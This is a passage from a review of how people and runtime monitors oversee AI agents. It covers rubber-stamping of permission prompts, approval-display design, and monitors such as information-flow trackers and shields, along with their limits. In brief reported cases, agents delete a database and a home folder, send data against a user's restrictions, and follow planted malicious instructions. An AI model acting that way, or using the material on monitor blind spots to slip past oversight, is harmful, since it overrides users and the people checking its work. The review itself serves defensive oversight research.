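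In their review of this research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that both experts and beginners are susceptible to the bias, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. People monitor poorly mainly when they have other tasks to do at the same time. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had found this in 1993, when volunteers handled two manual tasks while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers caught about 33% of the failures the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability kept changing. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all of them.

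None of these experiments involved reading a shell command, and their numbers wouldn't apply to that task. But their conditions resemble ordinary work with a coding agent, in which the prompts look alike, harm is far rarer than one request in 100, the agent is usually right, and the developer is trying to get something else done.

### Code review over seven months

The studies so far lasted weeks at most. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed people for up to seven months as they reviewed code written by AI agents. On GitHub, a site for sharing and developing software, an agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before it becomes part of the project. The researchers took 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten such requests, and ordered the reviews by how much experience the reviewer had at the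 time.

People approved 27.9% of the time in the earliest tenth of the reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Comparing tenths probably exaggerates the change, because only the busiest reviewers have a very long record and they may account for much of the latest tenth. Splitting each person's reviews into an early and a late half gives a smaller rise in the approval rate, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between the two halves, 52% of reviewers came to approve more often and 28% less often.

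Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers had good reason to trust the agents more, a growing workload pushed them toward approval, or they approved out of habit.

Several of their controls are relevant to *earned trust*. The typical size of a pull request didn't shrink, so the agents weren't just submitting smaller changes. In the same repositories, approval of human-written code fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. But improvements in the agents' code could also explain that contrast, and the makers of all four agents with enough data updated them that year. The researchers ran a regression for each reviewer to separate the effect of experience from that of the date, and found that experience predicted approval while the date added little. This doesn't settle the question, because a person's review count and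 the date both only go up, and the typical reviewer had just 17 reviews, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

Some evidence also supports the *workload* explanation. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, as it would if the backlog were growing. However, longer waits were barely associated with approval (a correlation of 0.08, which could easily be due to chance).

Yu and colleagues favor *habituation*, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because a reviewer who reads every line of a good change may have nothing to write. Better code would therefore also produce more approvals and fewer comments. They acknowledge that they didn't measure code quality, and without that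 measure the study can't distinguish careless approvals from deserved ones. It does establish that approval of agents' code rose as reviewers gained experience. A team that sees the same rise in its own records would have to check the approved code for defects to know whether the rise is a problem.

### What developers say they do

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The survey covered seven types, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. The rate for a single type ranged from 21%, for reading passwords and other sensitive files, to 36%, for connecting to the internet or outside tools.

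Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action with little scrutiny, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. A code reviewer can return to a finished change and compare it with the old version, whereas someone answering a permission prompt has to predict what an action will do. However, developers who compared versions line by line were more careful with four of the seven action types, including destructive commands.

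In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after adjusting for how long and how often people had used agents. People who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more unexamined approvals for six of the seven types of action. The survey can't show whether hearing about problems came before or after the habit of quick approval, and a quick approval may be sensible for a familiar action. But the survey doesn't support the idea that warning developers about incidents will make them read the prompts.

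The survey also suggests that reviewers often look for signs that the agent is off track rather than for danger. When asked why they step in, 65% chose that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and only 34% chose that it was about to run a risky command. A developer who checks only whether the agent is on track could easily approve a dangerous command that fits the task.

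Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." In the survey, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Anthropic's testers refused far fewer dangerous commands than these answers suggest. The two groups may differ, but people also judge their own attention poorly, because they remember little about requests they barely noticed.

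Some users respond to the burden by turning off approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, which the paper attributes to the hundreds of prompts they would otherwise have had to answer in a session. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. An organization measuring its reviewers' performance has to include these sessions, with a detection rate of zero.

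### Remedies

Changing the look of a warning slows habituation without stopping it. In the three-week phone experiment, the share of people who heeded the warnings fell from 87% to 76% when the warnings' appearance varied, compared with a fall to 64% when it didn't.

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many of an agent's submissions, and having a second person inspect the work after a reviewer approves many submissions in a row. They tested neither idea. A reviewer new to the project may be more alert but know less about it, a drawback of rotation that they can't measure with their data.

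Another approach is to make reviewers show that they understand a request before they can approve it. Sabri's *Stop Pressing 1* describes a pilot study in high school computer science classes that compares an ordinary confirmation prompt with one that requires students to predict what the agent will do. In another version, the agent writes the questions, to test whether a compromised agent could exploit them. The researchers plant misleading summaries, hidden changes to settings and other misbehavior, and record how often students catch these and how often they object to harmless requests. The abstract reports no results.

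Planted test cases have the best experimental support, though it comes from visual search. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) gave volunteers short bursts of practice with common targets and feedback on every answer. Afterward, the volunteers kept reporting more of the rare targets, even without feedback. Airports use a related method in which software inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags, then notifies the screener of the test.

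The same method could work for an agent's permission prompts, since Anthropic's experiment already showed how to change the text on the screen without running anything. Planted prompts would also let an organization measure its own reviewers' detection rate. Estimating one reviewer's rate to within about ten percentage points would take roughly 100 planted prompts, or 50 working days if one prompt in 50 is planted and the reviewer answers 100 prompts a day. The estimate will be too high if the reviewer learns to recognize the planted prompts.

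## What a reviewer must see and know

A reviewer who reads every request carefully can still approve a harmful one. The request may leave out the fact that makes the action harmful, or the reviewer may not know the system well enough to predict what it will do.

### Conflicts that pilots missed

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents. In each one, air traffic control sent clearances (instructions about matters such as altitude and route), and the pilots decided whether to let the automation carry them out. Each descent contained a different conflict, which the pilots often failed to detect, so they allowed actions they should have stopped.

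The conflicts were of two kinds defined in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999). In a *goal conflict*, the clearance itself is wrong: it might break a restriction on the flight or require something impossible, such as a descent to an altitude above the aircraft. In an *implementation conflict*, the automation carries out the clearance in a way the pilot doesn't expect, or does more or less than the pilot expects. Pilots did particularly badly with implementation conflicts and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

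A pilot can detect a goal conflict by comparing the clearance with something already known, such as the current altitude. To detect an implementation conflict, the pilot has to predict what the computer will do with the clearance. Olson explains that pilots of highly automated aircraft check particular instruments to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. An expected reading will be missing if the automation does too little, but the pilot has no reason to look at the display where an extra action appears.

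When a pilot enters a new landing runway in the 757's flight computer, the computer also deletes the altitude limits stored for the descent. The designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing from the opposite direction, which would make the old limits useless. But if the change is only to a parallel runway, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to respect those limits. Pilots often don't notice that the limits are gone.

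A reviewer can have the right information available and still miss the problem. In one simulator study that Olson describes, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. Pilots whose clearances were loaded into the computer automatically also knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft then climbed, some of these pilots wrongly thought the autopilot was broken and tried to fix it.

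Time pressure made detection worse. Research suggests that people in a hurry use less of the available information and settle on one strategy early. In 1995, the crew of a 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, accepted an unexpected change of approach and had to hurry. They meant to fly to a beacon called Rozo but entered "R," which the computer matched to a different beacon about 100 miles away in the opposite direction. They took almost a minute to realize that the aircraft had turned nearly all the way around, and it hit a mountain.

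*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) links poor detection to high trust in air traffic control and, more surprisingly, to low trust in the automation. Distrusting a system evidently doesn't help much if the reviewer can't predict what it will do. Detection didn't improve steadily with experience either. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft were the least likely to notice when the automation handled a clearance wrongly. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their training and didn't yet have enough experience to make up for it.

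### Knowing when to step in

The pilots at least had a specific proposal to judge. Under management by exception, the system keeps going, so the supervisor must first notice that a decision is needed.

Dekker and Woods explored this problem by presenting four air traffic controllers, an airline pilot and a flight dispatcher with an imagined future incident. In the scenario, aircraft choose their own routes and controllers intervene only when necessary. Two streams of traffic are about to cross when one aircraft loses its radio and stops reporting its altitude. It has just begun to climb, so nobody knows how high it is.

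The controllers considered taking control of all the incoming aircraft and spacing them five miles apart, but one of them objected, "It would be a mad scramble." They could have required every pilot to announce each maneuver, but a busy controller couldn't have kept up with the messages. Controlling only the nearest aircraft would have left planes in the same airspace flying under different rules. Even warning the other pilots would have been of little use, since nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. The controllers finally left the problem to the incoming pilots, who might have a better view of the aircraft on their collision-avoidance displays.

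Dekker and Woods describe a double bind in deciding when to intervene. An air traffic controller who intervenes early doesn't know which aircraft the problem will affect, and so has to restrict many of them on little evidence. A controller who waits understands the situation better but has less time to fix it. Experience may not resolve the dilemma, because a successful early intervention also removes any evidence of whether it was needed.

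An alarm with a fixed threshold doesn't solve the problem either, since its designers face the same choice between too early and too late. Dekker and Woods prefer automation that continuously shows how hard it is working to keep things under control, so that the supervisor can investigate before it fails. Their evidence comes from small group discussions around a static radar picture, without a hard time limit. It explains why the decision is difficult, but it can't show how often real controllers would get it wrong. Where an action can safely wait, an approval gate avoids the double bind by giving the reviewer time to investigate.

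### Showing the consequences

A single request can look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file named report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, but a reviewer who sees only the request can't know that the agent has filled the file with raw invoice rows.

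The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four approval displays, with 20 people using each. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, for 960 in total, and half of the requests broke the user's restrictions.

| What the display showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
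| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restrictions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last display showed, just above the decision buttons, that the agent would send the auditor an attachment made from raw invoice rows. It didn't label this a violation, so the volunteer still had to compare it with the user's instructions. The display relied on software that tracks which data went into each file.

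Nearly three quarters of the improvement came from adding information. Organizing the same facts better may have helped too, but the evidence is weaker. After adjustment for other differences, it reduced forbidden approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the organized display.

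The better displays also made people refuse more legitimate requests and take longer. In the invented gate, a harmful action costs $50,000, a wrong refusal $5 and a review $1. At those costs, if one action in 1,000 were harmful, switching from the plainest display to the best one would prevent about $15 of harm per action and add about $1.30 in costs, assuming that a review twice as long costs twice as much. The switch would stop being worthwhile if fewer than about one action in 12,000 were harmful. This calculation is optimistic, because the volunteers saw a forbidden request half the time, and people who rarely see one are likely to read less carefully.

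### When a clearer record raises false confidence

A good display can also make people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of a web-browsing agent. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three of the participants noticed. The agent's record was long and repetitive, and the participants found it tiring to read.

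The researchers then tried shorter summaries. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the two formats. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, which helps explain the difference. A sensible series of steps can still include one that was done badly, and a flowchart shows the order of the steps more clearly than how well each was done.

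For the third study, the researchers combined the list with links to the supporting evidence. When participants correctly spotted an error, they took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 using the original record. Their overall accuracy barely changed, from 73% to 77%. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence rose from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale. The study had only 12 participants, so the size of that increase is very uncertain.

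One likely reason is that the new display relied on the agent's own account, so it showed a green check mark next to any requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as complete. But in Hossain and colleagues' study, the facts came from a separate record of what the agent had done, and people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the organized display than with the log. The two studies differ in too many ways to prove that the source of the evidence made the difference. Still, a summary that repeats the agent's mistakes is little help in finding them, however easy it is to read. Hossain and colleagues haven't tested what happens when their own display is wrong, and they recommend doing so.

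### Approving plans and approving steps

Reviewers can also approve an agent's plan before it starts work. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that much of their oversight happened early. The developers set limits in advance and worked out plans with the agent, as well as watching agents work and reviewing the results.

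*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but planning did less to improve people's ability to correct a problematic action once it was visible. Correcting it depended on whether they could recognize that their judgment was needed.

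In Anthropic's figures, Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests, though not necessarily because the plans were dangerous. Users see a plan before the work begins and can compare it directly with what they wanted.

The pilots' results suggest that a plan review is likely to miss problems that arise during execution. A plan states the agent's goals, so reviewing it is a good way to find a goal conflict. But it gives much less detail about how the agent will carry out each step, and none about steps that the agent invents later. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database while trying to fix an unrelated problem, so a plan approved at the start of the session might not have mentioned a deletion. It would be sensible to review the plan and then require separate approval for irreversible steps, especially any that the plan didn't include.

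### What experts catch in radiotherapy

Radiotherapy offers a rare chance to measure how well experts perform at an approval gate. Before a patient's first treatment, a medical physicist reviews the plan, which specifies the dose and where the radiation should go. Clinics also keep records of errors that staff catch before anyone is hurt.

*Quality control quantification (QCQ)* (Ford, Terezakis and colleagues, 2012) used incident reports from two radiotherapy clinics to examine which of 15 common checks could have detected each error. Of the 292 most serious incidents and a sample of 30 minor ones, the physicist's review could have detected 63%, and every other check less than half. Seven checks together could have detected 97%, and adding more did not increase that share. The best combination included reviews by a physicist and a physician, a pause by the therapists before treatment, and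 measurements of the radiation during treatment.

These percentages describe what the checks could have caught if the people doing them had missed nothing within their scope. In *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016) measured what physicists actually caught at one institution. Over three years, 125 potentially serious errors that a physicist could have detected reached the review, and the physicists caught 47 (38%). The errors come from incident reports, which are an imperfect sample because physicists may fix some errors without reporting them, and errors that nobody noticed don't appear in the records.

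The gap matters to anyone relying on several layers of review. In Ford and colleagues' data, four different checks could have detected the average serious incident. If each check worked 38% of the time and their misses were independent, together they would catch 1 − 0.62⁴, or about 85%, of these incidents. The real figure could be lower, because reviewers often miss the same things. Olson reports that a second pilot catches relatively few errors, since both pilots have a similar understanding of the situation.

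Planted errors give a cleaner measurement. In *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans* (2018), Gopan, Smith and colleagues hid 17 errors in six mock patient charts and had eight physicists review them. The physicists detected an error in 67% of cases (95% confidence interval 58% to 75%). This is well above the 38% from the incident reports, perhaps partly because each mock chart contained several errors, far more than a physicist would normally see.

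Detection rates varied widely around the average, depending on the error. Physicists caught 92% of mismatches between the planned dose and the prescription, which they could check by comparing two numbers. They caught 93% of errors in the position of the isocenter, the point where the beams converge, when the error appeared in an X-ray-like image made for positioning the patient. They caught only 38% when the isocenter was in the wrong place in the planning software. Nobody noticed when a plan used the wrong CT scan. Such a plan can look consistent in every other respect. Few physicists reviewed that error, though, so the true detection rate could be as high as 39%.

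Automated planning creates the same difficulty. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, asked five physicists to review 20 prostate cancer plans that an AI system had produced. For five patients, the researchers had deliberately entered either too high a prescribed dose or too small a safety margin around the treatment target. The margin allows for movement and small positioning errors. The standard prostate margin was 4 millimeters at the back and 6 millimeters elsewhere, but the researchers entered 3 millimeters on all sides.

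Most of the physicists caught the wrong prescriptions, and none of them questioned a correct one. The margins were much harder to check. Two physicists never commented on them, so they missed every error. The other three caught every wrong margin but also flagged 37%, 69% and 87% of the correct ones. To judge a margin, the physicists had to measure small three-dimensional shapes by hand or recreate the margin in other software, which drew it slightly differently. Labels that identified the nonstandard margins didn't help, apparently because nobody expected to find that information there.

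The plans with wrong margins also appeared to meet their dose requirements, because the software calculated the dose for the wrongly drawn target. With the correct target, the typical minimum dose to 98% of the prostate area fell from 59.0 to 56.2 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation), below the required 57. A reviewer who checks a result against the faulty input that produced it will miss the error.

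Court and colleagues therefore want to catch the error at its source, with default margins and a warning when someone changes them. They also suggest checklists and automated verification. *Development and validation of a checklist* cites several studies in which checklists improved error detection, but a checklist can't make a margin easier to measure.

Reviewers sometimes recognize an error and still approve the work. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, five radiation therapists reviewed CT scans with planted problems. One of them pointed out every error aloud and clearly understood the danger, but was distracted by the surroundings and approved all the scans.

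### Approving exactly what will run

A careful decision does little good if the system then carries out a different action. Europe's rules for electronic payments address this by requiring the authentication code for a remote payment to be tied to the amount and recipient that the customer sees when approving it. If either changes, the code no longer works.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, apply the same principle to AI agents. In their design, a separate computer called a gateway sits between the agent and the tools it uses:

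1. The gateway receives the proposed action and records it in a standard form, including details such as every recipient of an email.
2. It creates the approval screen from that record. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box, marked as untrusted.
3. It computes a digest, a short code that works like a fingerprint of the record. If any detail changes, the digest changes too. When the user approves, their phone signs the digest.
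4. The gateway carries out the action from its stored record. The approval works only once and expires if nobody uses it in time.

The design by Kodathala and colleagues connects what the person sees to what the system does. Many existing agents lack this connection. Of the eight agent frameworks where the researchers could measure it, four allowed the action to change after approval. The researchers tested their design with simulated reviewers and AI models, so the results don't show how much better people would do with it.

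At Citibank, such a screen would have had to show staff nearly $1 billion leaving the bank, instead of a form whose default setting they misunderstood. They might still have missed the error, but they would at least have been approving the real transaction.

A reviewer can approve the exact command that runs and still not know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes an agent that tried to delete a file named "~". That symbol also stands for the user's home folder, and because the agent didn't mark it as an ordinary file name, the command deleted the whole folder.

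That paper's file system holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. The user can review the changed and deleted files instead of guessing the effects from the command. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes remained on hold, so a user could still have rejected them. This method works for changes to files but can't take back a password the agent has already read, so the system also lets users require permission before the agent opens sensitive files.

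### Conditions for a useful sign-off

| Sign-off is more likely to catch an error when... | Evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer is still reading carefully | Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts | The testers had nothing of their own at risk |
| The request includes the facts that make the action harmful | In Hossain and colleagues' study, extra information cut forbidden approvals from 55.0% to 32.5% | Half of the requests were forbidden |
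| The reviewer can predict everything the system will do | Olson and Sarter's pilots were most likely to miss automation that did more than they expected | 30 pilots on one type of aircraft |
| The reviewer has enough time | Olson and Sarter's pilots missed more conflicts under time pressure | Same study |
| The evidence doesn't depend on the agent's own account | Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study became more confident in wrong answers when a clearer display repeated the agent's claims | 12 people, and no comparison with independent evidence |
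| The reviewer can check the important detail directly | Gopan and colleagues' physicists caught 92% of mismatched doses but never noticed the wrong CT scan | Few reviews of each error |
| The reviewer can correct the goal before work begins | Chen and colleagues saw fewer problematic actions with plan-based supervision | Less improvement in correcting actions once they were visible |
| The problem becomes clear while there is still time to act | Dekker and Woods' controllers had no good option either early or late | Discussions of imagined incidents |
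| Several checks look for different errors | Ford and colleagues found that seven checks could have detected 97% of errors, compared with 63% for the best single check | What the checks could catch, not what they did catch |
| The system carries out exactly the approved action | Kodathala and colleagues' gateway runs only the action on the approval screen | No test with human reviewers |

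## What a runtime monitor can enforce

A runtime monitor applies the same checks to the ten-thousandth action as to the first, whereas boredom and time pressure make human reviewers less careful. But someone has to specify exactly what the monitor should prevent, and there are some requirements that no monitor can enforce, however precisely they are worded.

A monitor checks a *trace*, the sequence of events in one run of a system. For a software agent, the events might be "read file A," "copy A to B" and "send B to this address." The monitor receives each event just before it takes effect, compares the trace so far with its rule, and either lets the event through or intervenes.

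A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, as in "the agent never deletes the live database." Any trace that breaks this rule does so at a specific event, and nothing afterward can repair it. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, as in "the agent eventually answers every customer." No finite trace is enough to prove that this rule has failed, because the answer might still come.

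The exact definitions use *P*(σ) to mean that trace σ satisfies the rule *P*:

- *P* is a safety property if every trace σ that violates it has a finite beginning σ′ such that every trace starting with σ′ also violates it.
- *P* is a liveness property if every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it.

### Watching and halting

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that a monitor that can only watch a system and halt it enforces nothing but safety properties. The proof starts from what such a monitor knows, which is the events of the current run up to now. It follows that:

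- The rule must judge each run on its own. Whether an observer can infer a secret from a program's output, for instance, depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different. The monitor never sees that other run.
- Every beginning of an acceptable run must itself be acceptable. The monitor can't let a bad beginning pass in the hope that later events will make up for it, because the system might stop right there.
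- Every unacceptable run must become unacceptable after a finite number of events, since the monitor has to halt it at some definite point.

A rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property. Schneider gives the example of a seller who should provide a service once a customer has paid. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else after the payment, but it can't make the seller deliver, because if the seller stops acting, there is no action to block.

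A deadline turns some liveness properties into safety properties. For example, any violation of "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer" happens at a definite moment. But a monitor that only halts programs can't enforce this rule, because halting the program doesn't stop the clock. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it. The driverless vehicle poses the same difficulty because it keeps rolling when its software stops.

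### Holding actions back

Some monitors can suppress or insert actions as well as halt the system. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) studied these monitors, which they call *edit automata*, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*. They required that everything the monitor outputs obey the rule, and that the monitor leave runs that already obey the rule unchanged.

Suppose a program moves money by debiting one account and then crediting another, and a rule forbids a debit without a matching credit. The rule is not a safety property, because a trace that ends after the debit violates it but a later credit repairs the violation. A monitor that can only halt the program must either block every debit or risk leaving a transfer half finished. An edit automaton can hold the debit while reporting success to the program. The automaton releases both actions when the credit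 arrives, so no money moves if the credit never comes.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that this method works for *renewal properties*. An endless run satisfies a renewal property exactly when it keeps reaching points at which the run so far is acceptable. The monitor can release the actions it has held at each such point. The method also requires that the monitor can compute whether a finite run is acceptable, and that doing nothing is acceptable.

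The method fails for the rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens. A program could obey this rule while always opening the next file before closing the previous one. Some file would then always be open, so the monitor would hold everything back forever.

The monitor also can't simulate an action that depends on the outside world. If a program sends an email and waits for the reply, the monitor has to send the real email to get one, and it can't undo that afterwards. So it can hold back changes to files until a whole task is finished, but it can't hold back a conversation with a customer.

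### One rule as a state machine

Suppose a company wants to stop an agent from sending confidential data to outsiders. A simple rule, close to one of Schneider's examples, is "no external message after the agent has read a confidential file." A monitor for it needs only two states:

| State | Agent reads a confidential file | Agent sends an external message | Any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Allow, go to Exposed | Allow | Allow |
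| Exposed | Allow | Block | Allow |

This monitor blocks the leak the company fears, but it also blocks harmless work. Once the agent has opened one confidential file, it can't send any external message for the rest of the run.

A more precise monitor keeps a label for every file. A copy takes the label of the original, and a file made by combining several others takes the strictest of their labels. The monitor blocks an upload only if the file's own label is confidential. The table compares the two monitors on a harmful and a harmless trace. At the start, servers.csv is confidential and the other files are public. Copying a file counts as reading it.

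| Trace | Event | Two-state monitor | Monitor with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Copy servers.csv to report.txt | Allows, goes to Exposed | Allows, labels report.txt confidential |
| Harmful | Upload report.txt | Blocks | Blocks |
| Harmless | Copy servers.csv to backup.csv | Allows, goes to Exposed | Allows, labels backup.csv confidential |
| Harmless | Upload status.txt | Blocks | Allows |

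*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives a slightly different version of this example. It points out that the monitor has to allow an upload of report.txt before the copy and block the identical command after it, which a fixed list of permitted commands can't do. The labels also follow the data through any number of temporary files.

Some unnecessary blocking remains even with labels. If the agent displays the confidential file instead of just copying it, the contents enter its *context*, the text the language model is working from. The model could then repeat them in anything it writes. Tether therefore labels the context too, and once that label is confidential, Tether's sample rule blocks uploads to any host the user hasn't approved. After the agent has read the secret, the refined monitor is about as strict as the two-state one.

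### How well data tracking works

The consequence display that Hossain and colleagues tested on volunteers relies on a monitor of this kind. They also evaluated the monitor without human reviewers. It keeps a graph that links each file to the files it came from. For each proposed action, it returns a verdict of *allowed* or *violation*, or *unknown* if the record lacks events it needs.

On 120 test actions that broke the user's restrictions, the monitor reported 107 violations (89.2%), returned "unknown" for six and allowed seven. On 120 harmless actions, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice. Hossain and colleagues then had the monitor block any action it labelled a violation or "unknown" while agents worked on tasks with malicious instructions planted in the material. An agent based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, carried out a forbidden action in 43.3% of these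 runs without the monitor and 5.0% with it. It completed 104 of 120 harmless tasks without the monitor and 100 with it.

Most of the benefit came from the monitor's record of earlier steps. The monitor detected 86.2% of violations that depend on those steps when it had the full record, 60.0% without the links between files, and 20.0% without any record of past events. When the researchers made the record incomplete, the monitor's caution about unknowns meant the agent finished only 76.7% of its harmless tasks. The 120 forbidden test actions were scripted variants of just 24 attacks, so the detection rate is less certain than it would be with 120 independent attacks.

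The problem is harder for Tether, because its agents can run any command, and a command that starts a script doesn't show which files the script will open. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds its network requests, and records its system calls. If the rules permit everything the command did, Tether makes the file changes permanent and sends the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

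Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded runs from two collections of software and system-administration tasks. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs and 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). In 50 of those 74, the agent had edited a protected file that the task didn't mention, and a company might want to know about such edits anyway. Another 17 were blocked because of how Tether infers data flow. When a command searches every folder for a word, it opens every file, including secret ones, and Tether then treats the agent as having learned their contents.

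The 344 harmful runs exclude any with actions Tether couldn't trace, such as background processes and database queries. The researchers also refined their rules on runs from the same collections, so the false alarm rate could be higher on new work. The runs were recordings, so the agents couldn't try something else after a refusal, which might have let them complete some of the harmless tasks. Even at a false alarm rate of 4.7%, Tether would stop about 46 harmless runs for each harmful one if one run in 1,000 were harmful.

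### Shields

The monitors described so far compare an action with what has already happened, but some dangers require looking ahead. Bloem and colleagues introduced a monitor that does this, called a *shield*, in *Shield Synthesis* (2015). It guarantees that a system obeys a safety property while changing the system's output as little as possible. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and could do harm while it learns.

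Engineers compute the shield in advance from the safety property and a simplified model of the environment. The model may be crude, but it must include everything that the environment could really do. The computation treats the situation as a game in which the environment makes a move and the system responds:

1. Start with all the states that don't already break the rule.
2. Remove every state in which the environment has a move that leaves the system no response leading to a remaining state.
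3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.

The shield permits an action only if it leads to one of the remaining states.

A small grid, invented here, illustrates Alshiekh and colleagues' example of a car heading for a cliff. At each step, the car changes its speed by at most one, up to a maximum of three, and then moves that many squares. A car at speed 3 with one free square ahead will go over the edge, because even after slowing down it moves two squares. So will a car at speed 2 with no free squares. The first round of the computation removes these states. The second removes speed 3 with two free squares, because slowing down would leave the car at speed 2 with none. If the car is at speed 3 with five free squares, keeping its speed would leave two, so the shield forbids it, although the car wouldn't go over the edge until two steps later. The shield permits slowing to speed 2,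 which leaves three free squares.

A shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions to choose from, or wait for its choice and replace it if it isn't permitted. Either way, the guarantee doesn't depend on how the learner works.

A shield depends on its model, which is difficult to build. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the limited use of shields to the expertise and engineering effort that building the model takes, and offers software to reduce both. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that updates its model from experience. The learner then has to explore, sometimes beyond what the shield currently permits, so learning conflicts with safety.

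A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to harm, however unlikely that harm is, so it may permit almost nothing. A shield could instead accept a small risk, say a 1% chance of harm per run. But *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can both always keep the risk below such a limit and avoid interfering with any system that already respects it.

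The proof by Heck and colleagues uses an example that runs roughly as follows. A coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms, each with a button that causes harm, and the limit on the risk of harm is 50%. A robot that would press the button in only one of the rooms stays within the limit, but a robot that would press either button always causes harm. When the robot reaches for the button in the left room, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the right one. To guarantee the limit, the shield has to block at least one of the buttons, and it will then interfere with a robot that would have pressed only that button and stayed within the limit. As in Schneider's proof, the difficulty is that a limit on risk applies to all the runs that could have happened, while the monitor observes only one. Heck and colleagues also constructed shields that keep the safety guarantee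 and become more permissive as they process more records of past behavior.

### Rules about the order of actions

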